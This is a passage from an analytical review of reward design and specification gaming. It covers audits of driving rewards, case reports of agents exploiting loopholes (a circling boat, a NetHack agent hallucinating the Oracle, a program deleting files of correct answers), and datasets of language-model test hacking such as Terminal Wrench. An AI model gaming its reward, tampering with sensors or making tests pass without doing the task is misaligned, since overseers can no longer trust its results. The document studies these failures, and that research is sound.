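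The two rankings were almost uncorrelated, at 0.07 on a scale from −1 to 1. They ordered roughly 54% of pairs of rewards the same way, compared with 50% expected by chance. Other changes to the discount factor or the learning rate gave correlations between 0.04 and 0.12. The 5,196 rewards probably still included many that never described the task, so the correlation might be higher among rewards that a careful designer would consider.

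A smaller test avoids some of this problem. It used 107 rewards written by participants that worked at least in the easy layouts. One of these rewards kept the agent fed for 232,055 of a million training steps with one algorithm, but for only 107 steps with another. Booth and colleagues had picked this example for its extreme difference, and when they repeated the comparison 30 times, the gap shrank to about 139,000 steps against 15,000. For two of the four algorithms, the best of the 107 rewards was the true reward.

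In the observation study, Booth and colleagues counted a reward as overfitted if the participant who wrote it had tried and rejected another that did clearly better with at least one of three standard algorithms. Of the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easy layouts, 15 (68%) had overfitted. This was a rather lenient test, because one algorithm was enough and a "clear" advantage meant only four more steps per 200-step episode on which the agent was fed. When they averaged over the three algorithms instead, the figure was 11 of 24 (46%).

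Overfitting also makes research results harder to trust. If researchers tune a reward until their own algorithm does well and then use it to test a rival algorithm, the rival starts at a disadvantage. Booth and colleagues recommend writing two separate rewards, one that states the task and one that helps a particular algorithm learn it.

### An audit of driving rewards

Published rewards have had more than an hour's work, but they can have similar faults. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars. They took every such paper they had found at the leading robotics and machine learning venues and added some from venues that specialise in driving. They studied ten of the papers closely, and wrote to the authors for missing details. They applied eight checks:

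| Check | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Helper rewards that could change the best policy | 13 of 19 clearly used helper rewards; none of the 8 studied closely discussed a safety guarantee |
| Ranking outcomes differently from people | 7 of 9 ranked crashing halfway above staying parked |
| Accepting too much risk | 9 of 9 accepted more crashes than a drunk teenage driver has |
| Loopholes that trained agents exploit | No blatant case, one mild one |
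| Leaving out something important | No count given |
| Counting the same outcome twice | No count given |
| Design by trial and error | All 8 whose authors described their process |
| Incomplete description of the problem | 9 of 10 |

Knox and colleagues treat failing any of the first four checks as a fault and failing any of the others as a warning. They suspect that blatant loopholes were absent because trial and error had already removed them, which is an advantage of trial and error.

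The preference for crashing comes mostly from rewarding progress or speed. Under one reward function, a car that crashes halfway along a one-kilometre route earns about 501 points, nearly all for the distance it covered, while a parked car earns 0.

Only two of the nine rewards ranked staying parked above a certain crash, and both accepted a very high risk of one. One was for crossing an intersection. It gave 1 for getting across, −10 for a collision and −0.01 for every fifth of a second. Knox and colleagues assumed a 20-metre crossing that takes 4 seconds, with a time limit of 20 seconds:

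| Outcome | Return |
| --- | --- |
| Crosses safely | 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 |
| Waits until time runs out | −1 |
| Crashes halfway | −10 − 0.1 = −10.1 |

If the car crosses safely with probability p, driving is exactly as good as waiting when:

0.8p − 10.1(1 − p) = −1

This gives p ≈ 0.835, or about five safe crossings for every crash. The reward favours driving over waiting even if the car crashes every 110 metres. The strictest reward in the audit still favours driving with a crash about every kilometre, which is about 2,000 times as often as Knox and colleagues' estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old American. By the same calculation, the intersection reward would need a collision penalty of about 180,000 instead of 10 to favour driving only when the car crashes no more often than that teenager.

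A car trained on this reward wouldn't necessarily crash so often, because crossing safely still earns the most reward. The penalty matters when the car can't drive safely enough and should stay put. One argument for a small penalty is that a large one may teach a car that still drives badly never to move. Knox and colleagues reply that designers can start training from a better policy, or raise the penalty gradually as the car improves.

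The exact crash rates depend on assumptions about speeds and distances, and most of the rewards were for simulated cars, including one in a racing game. The audit shows that published rewards often fail simple checks, but not how carefully a company would design the reward for a car on a public road.

Rewards that produce successful agents may still leave out part of what people want. *RDA* (2026) describes a system that uses AI models to write rewards. In the paper's tests, a simulated humanoid trained on human-written rewards completed its task with a package by kicking or throwing it instead of pushing it smoothly.

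### Scoring a reward against human rankings

The crash check needs no training, only a comparison between the reward's ranking of two outcomes and a person's. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turned this idea into a score called the *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient*. A person compares pairs of example episodes, and a program compares the same pairs by their return. If there are no ties:

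score = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

In their example, a safe drive has a return of 10, a parked car 0 and a crash −50. A drive with a 10% chance of crashing then has an average return of 4, so the reward ranks it above staying parked, while a person would probably rank it below. The reward and the person agree on the other five pairs, so the score is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. The score counts all disagreements equally, however serious they are.

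Muslimani and colleagues asked 11 practitioners to choose between pairs of reward functions for the Hungry Thirsty task. When the practitioners had only the reward numbers, they picked the function that trained better agents 65% of the time. With a score for how well each function matched an expert ranking, they did so 93% of the time, or 95% with a chart of the rankings as well. The test favoured the score because the researchers generated the "expert" ranking from the true reward, which designers normally don't have.

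In a later experiment with a harder task, described in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 practitioners to set the eight weights of a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft. All of them saw 15 pairs of clips, a human expert's preferences and the return of each clip, but only six also saw the score. Agents trained on those six people's rewards touched down on the landing pad in 63% of attempts, compared with 20% for the other five. With groups this small, the size of the difference is very uncertain. People who saw the score adjusted the weights almost as often as the others, 44 times on average compared with 50.

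It is also unclear how many comparisons a designer needs. In Hungry Thirsty, scores based on 12 ranked episodes closely matched those based on 1,200. But in a racing game, *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) found that it took about 100 comparisons, all made by an AI model, before the score predicted which trained agents would win later comparisons comfortably better than guessing.

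Unlike these studies, *Goals vs. Rewards* (Rani, Booth and Sreedharan, 2025) tested whether people do better stating a goal than writing a reward function. The participants, who had no AI expertise, strongly preferred stating a goal, but they were just as good at writing and interpreting rewards as goals.

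## Case reports: agents that earned the reward and missed the goal

Trial and error may have removed the worst loopholes from the driving rewards before anyone audited them. Case reports describe loopholes before they were fixed. Most cases below involve reinforcement learning in games and simulators. One involves an evolutionary algorithm, which makes random changes to a population of designs and keeps the ones that score best.

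### Rewards that an agent can collect repeatedly

CoastRunners is a computer game about a boat race. Players get points for hitting targets along the route, but none for progress around the course. OpenAI's researchers included it in an internal set of racing games for testing learning algorithms, and used the game's score as the reward. According to *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), they assumed the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race.

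The agent found an isolated lagoon with three targets that reappear after a boat knocks them over. It steered the boat in a large circle, timed to hit each target just as it reappeared. The boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, but the agent still scored 20% more on average than human players, and more than was possible by completing the course normally.

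The boat gained points much as the circling bicycle did, by returning to a place where it could earn them again. Krakovna and colleagues describe the points as a shaping reward given to the agent, but according to OpenAI, they were part of the game. The researchers had therefore adopted a scoring system designed for human players, who mostly want to finish the race anyway, rather than written a bad formula for this task. OpenAI suggested human demonstrations or feedback as remedies, but didn't report a repaired version.

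A similar loophole appeared in *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark in which teams of agents fight small battles from the strategy game StarCraft II. Each agent controls one unit, and the game's built-in program controls the enemy. The goal is to win as many battles as possible, but the default reward also includes points for damaging and killing enemy units.

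Some enemy units have shields, which attackers must remove before they can injure the unit. The shields grow back if nobody attacks for a while. In *AI Finds A Way*, Samvelyan recalls that the agents learned to let the shields recover and then shoot them down again, instead of killing the enemy when they had the chance.

*SMAClite* (2023) gives a formula for the benchmark's reward: the health and shield points removed from enemies, divided by the total available (including any bonuses) and multiplied by 20. The following illustration assumes one enemy with 100 health points and 50 shield points, and ignores bonuses and discounting:

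| Behaviour | Points removed | Return |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kill the enemy at once | 150 | 20 |
| Remove its shields ten times and never kill it | 500 | 67 |
| Remove its shields ten times, let them regrow, then kill it | 650 | 87 |

The agents can therefore earn more than three times the intended maximum without winning. *AI Finds A Way* says that the researchers patched this exploit, but not how. They may not have changed the formula, since *SMAClite* still warns that regrowing shields can push the total above 20. One solution would be to subtract points whenever shields regrow, so that damage and recovery cancel out, as the potential-based helpers do.

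An agent can also collect repeated rewards even when each event counts only once. In the video game Pokémon Red, a player may take tens of thousands of actions before winning the first badge. To encourage an agent to explore, the programmer Peter Whidden rewarded it for seeing new screens. The program kept shrunken copies of earlier screens and gave a reward whenever the current one didn't closely match any of them.

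This got the agent out of the starting room and into the town outside, where it stayed in one area. Animated water and flowers and people walking around there kept combining to produce screens that counted as new. If three people can each stand in any of 20 places, for instance, there are 6,840 possible arrangements, without counting changes in the water and flowers. Whidden raised the threshold so that small differences no longer counted, and the agent began to explore the rest of the map.

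### Checks that pass for the wrong reason

A reward often depends on a measurement meant to show that the agent has done something. In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (2017), Popov, Heess and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a Lego brick and stack it on another. The arm had 7.5 seconds for each attempt. When only a finished stack earned a reward, the agent learned nothing, so the researchers added smaller rewards for reaching the brick and grasping it.

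To detect whether the arm had grasped the brick, the program checked whether the brick was at least 3 centimetres above the table. Its designers reasoned that this was "only possible if the arm is holding the brick". But one version measured the height from the wrong point on the brick, which according to Krakovna and colleagues was on the bottom face. The agent flipped the brick over, which raised its bottom face, and received the reward without picking the brick up.

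A full description of a stacked brick needs more than the obvious repair of measuring from a different point. Krakovna and colleagues would also require the brick's top face to be above its bottom face, and its bottom face to line up with the top of the other brick. Designers can easily forget one of these conditions because people take them for granted.

Popov and colleagues ran into two other problems while designing the reward. One agent learned to grasp the brick in a way that didn't suit stacking. Another held the brick but didn't stack it, because stacking meant losing the grasping reward before receiving the stacking reward. They eventually found a five-component reward that worked, and the trained arms stacked the bricks in 95.5% of 1,000 trials from random starting positions.

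Jon Bird and Paul Layzell's evolved radio, reported in 2002, shows that a misleading measurement can also cause trouble outside a simulator. They used an evolutionary algorithm to design a physical circuit to produce a steady signal at 25,000 cycles per second. They deliberately left out capacitors, which engineers normally use to set the timing in such a circuit. Each design earned points for producing any measurable signal, for how close the signal was to the target frequency and for how steady it was.

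Some circuits got nearly perfect scores, but Bird and Layzell saw on an oscilloscope that the output frequency was fluctuating rapidly. The circuits were working as radio receivers: the tracks on the circuit board acted as an aerial, and the circuits amplified radio waves from nearby computers. The test had sampled the output for only 2 milliseconds, or 50 cycles at the target frequency, and the radio signals were stable enough for that long.

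An agent playing NetHack, a 1987 dungeon game that displays characters and monsters as text symbols, met the condition for a reward by changing what it saw. In one standard task, the agent must find the Oracle, a character who lives several levels down. It receives a reward of 50 when the Oracle's symbol appears in a cell next to its own. This reward is so sparse that an agent trained on it alone learned nothing.

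In *Motif*, Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) showed a language model pairs of short messages from the game, such as "The door opens", and asked which suggested better play. They trained a reward model on its choices and added the reward model's output to the reward for finding the Oracle. The resulting agent completed the task in about 30% of attempts, though *AI Finds A Way* gives the figure as 40%. Nobody had previously reported meaningful progress on this task without human demonstrations.

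However, the agent almost never left the first level. It did the following instead:

1. It survived for thousands of turns until it met a monster called a yellow mold.
2. It killed the mold and ate the corpse, which causes hallucinations.
3. It let another monster approach and didn't attack it. To a hallucinating player, monsters look like random characters from elsewhere in the game.
4. It stayed alive until the monster happened to look like the Oracle.

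The program counted the task as complete because it checked the symbol on the screen. In *Wireheading and misalignment by composition on NetHack*, Pierluca D'Oro, who co-led the project, calls this "wireheading" because the agent manipulated the sensor its reward was based on. The behaviour is close to reward tampering, although the agent made only legal moves in the game.

Klissarov and colleagues then created a version of the task that counted success only if the agent wasn't hallucinating. Agents trained with the combined reward could still solve it, but less often. So the method did help agents find the real Oracle, though not as much as the original success rate suggested.

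### Winning by leaving the game

Sometimes the reward measures the right thing, but the environment allows an unwanted way to achieve it. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues trained two teams to play hide-and-seek in a simulated space with movable boxes and ramps. At each step, the hiders received 1 if they were all out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers received the opposite. The hiders had time to prepare before the seekers could move.

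In early versions of the game, the play area had no boundary. The hiders learned to pick up a wall and run backwards for ever, holding it between themselves and the seekers. This kept them hidden, as the reward required, but ruined the game. The researchers then enclosed the play area with walls and added a penalty of 10 for going too far outside it.

The StarCraft agents also found a way to win by running out of the area in which the learning software controlled them. The game's built-in program then took over and fought the battle fairly well. Jakob Foerster, another of the benchmark's creators, recalls in *AI Finds A Way* that the researchers saw the rewards rising in these early experiments and thought the agents were learning to fight.

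Those experiments didn't use the points for damage, so the agents weren't exploiting a faulty helper reward. Their side did win, but the researchers had wanted the agents to learn how to fight, so they changed the rules at the boundary to stop the built-in program from taking over.

### Repairs to the reward or the environment

In all of these cases, the loophole depends on both the reward and the environment, so a designer can usually close it by changing either one. In the race, where hitting targets earned points, there would have been no loophole if the targets hadn't reappeared or if the reward had depended only on finishing. In the table, bold type marks repairs that the researchers are known to have made, and the others are suggestions.

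| Loophole | Change to the reward | Change to the environment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Boat circling for points | Count only the first hit on each target | Stop targets reappearing |
| StarCraft shields | Subtract points when shields regrow | Stop shields regrowing |
| Pokémon animations | **Require a bigger difference between screens** | Freeze the animations |
| Flipped Lego brick | Check which way up the brick is | Use a brick that the arm can't tip over |
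| Radio circuit | Measure the signal for longer | Shield the circuit from radio waves |
| NetHack hallucination | **Count success only when the agent isn't hallucinating** | Remove hallucinogens from the dungeon |
| Hiders running away | **Penalise leaving the play area** | **Put walls around it** |
| StarCraft units leaving | Penalise leaving the controlled area | **Stop the built-in program taking over** |

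The two kinds of repair can have different side effects. Removing hallucinogens would make NetHack a different game, whereas the extra condition leaves the game unchanged. Raising the threshold for what counts as a new screen may make the Pokémon agent ignore small changes that matter. Replacing the raw screens with a list of the things on them might also help, because a flower would count as the same flower however it moves. But *AI Finds A Way* warns that the agent could then find new ways to produce novelty within that list.

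A change to the environment can also remove the need for a risky reward. In another experiment, Popov and colleagues started each attempt partway through a successful stacking movement. This put the agent close enough to the goal to learn from a reward for the finished stack alone, without the helper rewards that had caused trouble. However, producing these starting positions required a controller that could already stack the bricks.

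### Stronger search and repeated repairs

A loophole can go unnoticed because no agent has been able to exploit it. The reward for finding the Oracle had the same flaw before Klissarov and colleagues used it, but an agent trained on that reward alone never learned to use the flaw. To do so, an agent must survive for thousands of turns, kill a particular monster, eat it and then avoid a fight. The agent learned enough about the game from the language model's reward to do this. An agent trained only on the language model's reward played sensibly and never visited the real Oracle or an imagined one. Klissarov and colleagues call the effect of adding the two rewards "misalignment by composition".

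In hide-and-seek, the agents explored more strategies because they trained for longer. After about 25 million episodes, the hiders were building forts out of boxes, and after another 75 million, the seekers were using ramps to get in. The hiders then learned to lock the ramps in place at the edge of the play area. Baker and colleagues expected this to be the last new strategy, but after 380 million episodes, the seekers learned to climb from a locked ramp onto a box and ride it to the hiders' fort.

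The agents could ride the boxes because the simulator let them push themselves along even when they weren't touching the ground, and an agent that held the box beneath it carried the box along. In a typical run, the agents took 34 hours, or about 132 million episodes, to reach the stage of locking ramps. At that rate, box surfing would have taken roughly four days to appear, so a team that stopped after two days would have had no sign that the simulator allowed it.

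Box surfing also appeared after the researchers stopped hiders from running away, as did a trick in which hiders pushed a ramp into a corner at just the right angle to force it through the wall, where the seekers couldn't use it. The simulator already had these flaws, but the agents had little reason to learn anything else while running away always won.

Box surfing is less clearly a failure. Baker and colleagues list it among six stages of strategy and let the hiders respond by locking all the boxes. The reward was meant to get the seekers to find the hiders, and they did. A researcher studying realistic tool use would want to fix the simulator, but one studying how inventive the agents could be might not.

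The two StarCraft exploits are weaker evidence that repairs expose new loopholes, because their order is uncertain. *AI Finds A Way* reports that the units escaped the controlled area after the researchers had patched the shield exploit, but Foerster places the escape in the first experiments, before the agents received points for damage.

NetHack is a clearer example of a safeguard that closes one loophole but leaves another open. Klissarov and colleagues divided the reward for each game message by the cube of the number of times it had appeared in the episode. The second appearance therefore earns an eighth of the first reward, and the total for a message can't exceed about 1.2 times the first reward, however often it repeats. Without this rule, agents got stuck in endless loops, trying to interact with objects they couldn't use.

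The same rule would have left the boat almost no reward to collect in the lagoon. But it did nothing to prevent the hallucination exploit, which didn't involve collecting the same reward repeatedly.

A more capable agent doesn't always exploit more loopholes. In a 2022 OpenAI project described in *AI Finds A Way*, an agent learned to play Minecraft by imitating videos of human players, then practised with rewards for obtaining useful items. It found a glitch that made an item appear in its inventory without being crafted. This earned the reward, but the item was useless, so the agent couldn't go on to make better tools.

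A version that had imitated only the opening minutes of human games avoided this problem, probably because it had learned basic crafting more thoroughly. Once it could make advanced items, using the glitch would have lost it more reward than it gained. More skill at racing wouldn't have helped in CoastRunners, because the shortcut there earned more reward than the real task.

Chance details can also affect whether an agent exploits a loophole. When Klissarov and colleagues reworded their instructions to the language model without changing the meaning much, the trained agent went down through the dungeon to look for the real Oracle, even though the loophole was still there and the rewording wasn't meant to close it.

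### Are these just bugs?

An engineer might reasonably say that these are ordinary bugs and that competent people fix them. Most were easy to fix once someone noticed them. Whidden changed one threshold, and the NetHack task needed one extra condition. Popov and colleagues went through several faulty rewards before their arm stacked bricks reliably. None of these fixes required a new theory of how to state goals. The published cases were also selected for being striking.

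These faults were harder to notice than a typical bug, which makes a program crash or fail its tests, because the results looked good. The StarCraft rewards were rising, the radio circuit had a nearly perfect score, and the NetHack agent had apparently made progress on a task that had defeated earlier methods. The researchers discovered the problems by watching the agents or, with the circuit, by examining its output. D'Oro writes that they looked at the successful NetHack policies out of curiosity about what the agent was doing.

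Finding these loopholes in advance would have taken more than reading the reward function, though some look easy in hindsight. The StarCraft formula contains no obvious mistake. A reader would have had to see that shield damage earned points and remember that shields regrow, as a StarCraft player might. To find the NetHack loophole, someone would have had to know that the program checked the displayed symbol, that hallucination changes the symbols, and that an agent could survive long enough to use this. Comparing outcomes, as the audit did with crashed and parked cars, works only if somebody has thought of both outcomes.

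Watching the agent works well when a person can quickly see that something is wrong, as with a burning boat going in circles. It is less reliable when the behaviour is long or complicated, or when it looks right, as it did when a robot gripper only appeared to hold an object. Baker and colleagues expect judging agents by observation to become impractical as environments grow, so they proposed tests for particular abilities, such as navigation and construction.

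Another reply to the "just a bug" argument is that designers also make false assumptions about the real world. Krakovna and colleagues argue that a false assumption about the environment is the underlying problem in box surfing, even though real boxes don't behave that way. Their hypothetical example is a system for reducing traffic whose designers assume that the software controlling the roads has no security flaws. The radio circuit is a real example. Bird and Layzell did not use a simulator, and the computers that supplied the signal were ordinary laboratory equipment.

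## How the cases are collected and classified

The circling boat, the flipped Lego brick and the evolved radio all appear in a public spreadsheet that Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind, started in April 2018. Anyone who cites such a collection as evidence depends on how its compiler found, chose and checked the cases.

### Collections of stories

Krakovna began with 30 examples, mostly from other people's lists, and invited the public to submit more through an online form. Krakovna and colleagues reported that the list had about 60 entries by April 2020. *Specification Gaming Examples*, an unofficial copy made in 2021 or later, has at most 62.

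Krakovna decides whether a behaviour qualifies. It must fit the definition of specification gaming and be clearly a hack, not just a poor solution. Each entry has a short description, the original source and usually the name of whoever suggested it. The sources include journal papers, YouTube videos and a tweet about a robot vacuum cleaner that learned to drive backwards because it had no bumpers at the back. The list has no column for whether anyone checked the story or how often the behaviour occurred.

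Short summaries can also misdescribe the original. According to one entry, neural networks meant to classify mushrooms never learned anything about the images. The entry cites *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), which describes the same loophole in a different task. Agents had to learn by trial which objects were safe to eat. Food and poison always alternated, so the networks learned to do the opposite of whatever had just worked. The account mentions no images, and it mentions mushrooms only as an example of a poisonous item.

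Lehman, Clune and their co-organisers collected their stories by writing to mailing lists for researchers who work with evolutionary algorithms and artificial life. They received 90 submissions and published 32, which they call a "greatest hits" collection. The researchers who submitted the chosen stories became co-authors, so the accounts are mostly first-hand, though some of the experiments were more than twenty years old by then. Only two of the collection's four categories, flawed scoring rules and exploited bugs, concern gaming. The other two are solutions that were better than expected and solutions that resembled something in nature.

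*AI Finds A Way* is a sequel that covers the rest of machine learning, and Lehman, Clune and Krakovna are three of its six authors. They posted a call on social media and approached researchers who they thought had a good story, including some who had told them one over drinks at a conference. Of the 26 accounts, they count 16 as new, although several of these add details to published work. The other ten come from interviews, blog posts and papers. The paper lists the source of every account, which makes it easier to check than the spreadsheet. It mostly leaves out staged tests of whether a model would deceive or threaten someone. Some of its accounts are plain successes, such as AlphaGo's move 37.

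These collections overlap. At least a dozen of the spreadsheet's entries come from Lehman and colleagues, and the boat and the radio are in both the spreadsheet and *AI Finds A Way*. A story that appears in two catalogues may therefore rest on a single report. First-hand accounts can also conflict, as they do about which StarCraft exploit came first.

### Datasets of recorded attempts

In 2025 and 2026, researchers also released collections of full records of what AI agents did, which programs can search. METR (2025), an organisation that tests AI models, published one called MALT, with records of language models working on software and research tasks. Some of the models misbehaved unprompted, and others because the researchers asked them to.

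Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Terminal Wrench*, looked for flawed tasks instead of waiting for stories about them. They took 1,860 tasks from five public benchmarks in which an agent works by typing commands into a computer, and automatic tests decide whether it has succeeded. The collection took three steps:

1. They told language models to look for ways to pass the tests without doing the task as intended, and ran more than 40,000 attempts.
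2. Another language model judged each attempt. At least one attempt looked like a hack in 395 tasks.
3. They made further attempts on those 395 tasks and checked the results with automatic classification and manual spot checks, which left 331 confirmed tasks and 3,632 recorded hacks.

Unlike the collections of stories, this one covers a known number of tasks, and agents could cheat on about 18% of them. The true share may be higher, because agents might find ways to cheat on more tasks if they made a hundred attempts at each instead of about twenty. The figure measures how many of the tests can be cheated, not how often models cheat without being asked. Even when asked to cheat, the models differed greatly in how often they solved the task properly. Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 1,027 of 2,462 attempts in the released data, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 38 of 2,163.

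Because the dataset is public, Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026) were able to check it in *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*. Bercovich and colleagues had released a second version of each hack, rewritten to remove any mention of hacking, so that people could test whether a detector recognises the behaviour itself. Belenky and colleagues used a language model to search these rewritten records for leftover references to the instruction, such as an agent describing itself as an authorised tester. It flagged 1,246 of the 3,632 records, or 34.3%. They had set the search to flag too many rather than too few, so the real share is probably lower. According to the dataset's documentation, which they quote, the 3,632 hacks include some that the judge considered non-serious.

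*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) adds loopholes, such as a hidden solution or tests that the agent can read, to 89 tasks. Because the researchers know where these loopholes are, a program can record each time an agent uses one, without relying on a judge. The program can't detect the use of any loophole they didn't plant.

*RH-Detect* (2026) combines nine such datasets, with 72,384 rows in all, and has since added Terminal Wrench and one other. This total is a poor measure of how widespread reward hacking is, because many of the rows are honest attempts included for comparison, and researchers produced many of the hacks on purpose.

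### Sorting the same two cases

The compilers and other researchers have proposed several ways to classify cases. Two cases from the previous section show how these classifications differ: the boat that circled to hit reappearing targets, and the NetHack agent that hallucinated until another monster looked like the Oracle. Any placement below without a named source is an independent judgement.

Some cases can be classified under either a flawed reward or a loose environment. *AI Finds A Way* files the boat under flawed rewards, but adds that the agent probably wouldn't have circled if the targets had been laid out differently or the track had had no lagoon. The NetHack case could also go either way. The reward was flawed because it depended on a displayed symbol, and the environment was too loose because it allowed hallucination. *AI Finds A Way* avoids this choice by putting the case in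 a separate chapter on large pretrained models.

Lehman and colleagues use a similar division and have similar trouble applying it. In one of their cases, an algorithm looking for low-energy arrangements of carbon put all the atoms in the same place, because the physics model allowed it. In another, a program for stopping aircraft on a carrier produced forces so large that the simulator's numbers overflowed to zero, which earned a perfect score for a gentle landing. Both exploited faulty physics, but Lehman and colleagues classify the first as a flawed scoring rule and the second as a bug.

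A 2018 research agenda by Jan Leike and others at DeepMind separates reward gaming, where the reward function wrongly gives a high reward to unwanted behaviour, from reward tampering, where the agent interferes with the process that produces the reward. Tom Everitt and others later divided tampering into changing the reward function and corrupting its input.

The boat is a case of gaming. The NetHack agent seems to have corrupted the information, since it changed what the screen displayed. But one could equally say that the program measured what it was meant to, a symbol in the next cell, and that its designers misunderstood the symbol. That would make the case gaming, like that of the flipped Lego brick, whose bottom face really was high above the table.

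Krakovna and colleagues argue more generally that the line is blurred. Any objective exists somewhere in the world, in a computer's memory or a person's head, so an agent that acts in the world may be able to change it. Their example is a traffic system whose objective is to satisfy its users. It could give them useful directions or nudge them towards destinations that are easier to reach. Nudging influences the users' preferences, which are the objective, but Krakovna and colleagues find no clear distinction between the two.

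Krakovna's use of "tampering" has varied. An evolved player of the Atari game Q\*bert found a bug that made the platforms blink and gave it nearly a million points. Krakovna once called this tampering because the fault lay in how the reward was implemented. The 2020 article treats simulator bugs as false assumptions about the environment and reserves "tampering" for agents that manipulate the objective. Lehman and colleagues list the Q\*bert case under bugs.

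The distinction is still useful at the extremes, because a better reward formula would have prevented the boat's behaviour but wouldn't help against an agent that can overwrite its own score.

**Sources of the problem.** *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and others, lists six reasons why an agent may be able to hack its reward:

- The reward depends on an incomplete view of the world, so a cleaning robot could stop seeing mess by closing its eyes.
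- The system is complicated, which makes bugs more likely.
- The reward involves an abstract concept that a learned model has to recognise, and such models can be fooled.
- The designer chose a measure that usually goes with success but stops doing so under strong optimisation (Goodhart's law).
- The reward feeds on itself, as when popular advertisements get more space and so become more popular.
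- The reward is computed by something in the environment that the agent can reach.

The boat fits the fourth reason, and the NetHack agent fits the first. NetHack is also an extremely complicated game, so the second reason applies too. The list describes weaknesses that can occur together, so it isn't much use for dividing cases into groups, though a designer can use it as a checklist.

**Mechanisms of Goodhart's law.** Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms. In the *regressional* kind, choosing the highest score also selects for large errors, as in the earlier example with noisy scores. In the *extremal* kind, the measure tracks the goal in ordinary conditions but not in unusual ones, as with the self-driving cars that blocked the slip roads. In the *causal* kind, raising the measure doesn't bring about the goal. In the *adversarial* kind, someone with different aims manipulates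 the measure, as when job applicants fill their CVs with the words that a recruiter's software looks for.

The NetHack case is causal, since the Oracle's presence normally causes its symbol to appear, but producing the symbol doesn't bring the Oracle any closer. The boat case could be extremal, because human players rarely circle in a lagoon. It could also be causal, because following the course normally leads to both points and a finish, while collecting points another way doesn't lead to a finish. If the trained agent counts as the adversary, every case is adversarial and the category becomes useless.

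Wang and colleagues propose a newer scheme that classifies cases by which part of the evaluation a model exploits. At the *feature* level, the model exploits surface traits that tend to go with a high score, such as length. At the *representation* level, it skips the real work but produces something that looks the same to the evaluator, such as a correct answer with invented reasoning. At the *evaluator* level, it exploits weaknesses in the evaluator itself, and at the *environment* level, it interferes with tests, logs or sensors. The NetHack agent belongs at the environment level. The scheme was designed for large models and fits the boat poorly, although points are arguably a surface trait of good racing.

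| Scheme | Boat | NetHack agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flawed reward or loose environment | Flawed reward | Either |
| Gaming or tampering | Gaming | Either |
| Source of the problem | Goodhart's law | Incomplete view, complicated system |
| Goodhart mechanism | Extremal or causal | Causal |
| Level of exploitation | Feature, loosely | Environment |

The schemes group cases differently partly because they use different criteria. The first is based on where to make a repair, the second on what the agent did, and the fourth on why the measure stopped working. Two cases can therefore belong together in one scheme and apart in another. For instance, an evolutionary algorithm wrote programs to repair faulty software, and one of them deleted the files containing the correct answers. The test then gave every program a perfect score. Lehman and colleagues class this as a flawed scoring rule, along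 with the case of the creatures that scored well for speed by falling over. Under the 2018 definition, deleting the files is tampering but falling over is not.

(Researchers who build flawed rewards on purpose sort them in yet another way, by whether the proxy gives an aim the wrong weight, measures the wrong thing or covers too small an area.)

It is also unclear how broad the categories should be. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* asks whether cases as different as AI failures and company executives who inflate earnings to get a bonus belong in the same category, and suggests sorting Krakovna's list by Goodhart mechanism to find out. Several people would have to sort the cases separately, because a scheme is of little use if they can't agree on where the cases go. Other schemes are finer. Bercovich and colleagues use 11 categories that may overlap, and assign 6,447 labels to their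 3,632 hacks. One of the datasets in *RH-Detect* has 54 subcategories.

### Deciding what counts as a hack

A hack and a poor solution can look alike because both fail to do what the designer wanted, but a hack earns a high score. Anyone can check the score, but judging whether a high-scoring behaviour is a hack requires knowing what the designer intended, and the designer may never have considered that behaviour.

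Some entries in Krakovna's list are hard to classify. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, an agent found a way to make a key reappear. The entry describes this as a flaw in the emulator but adds that it may be an intentional feature of the game, in which case the agent was simply playing well. Classification can also depend on whose intention counts. Eurisko, a program from the early 1980s, won a war-game tournament two years in a row by exploiting loopholes in the rules. One of its fleets consisted of a huge number of ships that could neither move nor defend themselves. The tournament's organisers presumably hadn't intended that, but if Eurisko's author wanted to win, the program did what its author wanted.

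A third entry comes from an artificial life simulation in which having children required no energy. One species evolved to do little but mate and eat its offspring. This behaviour succeeded because survival was the only test.

Automated judges face the same problem. Bercovich and colleagues have a category for trivially simple methods that pass the tests, with 339 hacks. Such a method may be a cheat or an efficient solution, depending on what the task was meant to show. Another category, with 849 hacks, is for solutions that follow the wording of the task but violate its intent. The judge has to infer that intent from a written description that must be incomplete, since it left a loophole.

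### What the collections can establish

One well-documented case is enough to show that something can happen. The radio circuit, for example, showed that loopholes can occur outside simulators. A varied collection also helps designers by showing how hard it is to foresee many different loopholes, even though each one looks easy to avoid in hindsight.

Collections can also show that a mechanism recurs. In 1994 Karl Sims bred simulated creatures for speed, and they evolved to be tall and fall over. In 2018 a reinforcement learning agent that could redesign its own body gave itself extremely long legs and fell forwards to reach its goal. *AI Finds A Way* concludes from such pairs that reward hacking isn't specific to one kind of algorithm. The inference is sound because it requires only that both cases happened.

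The claims about frequency are weaker. Lehman and colleagues say their anecdotes highlight "how common and widespread" surprising results are, and *AI Finds A Way* calls the tendency towards unexpected behaviour commonplace. The anecdotes' variety supports "widespread" but not "common", because nobody counted the projects in which nothing odd happened. Lehman and colleagues suggest surveying practitioners to measure how often they are surprised. Booth and colleagues' survey of reward designers comes closer to a rate than any of the collections of anecdotes.

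The number of cases is arbitrary. Krakovna's list groups four different hide-and-seek exploits into one entry but has three entries for Sims's creatures.

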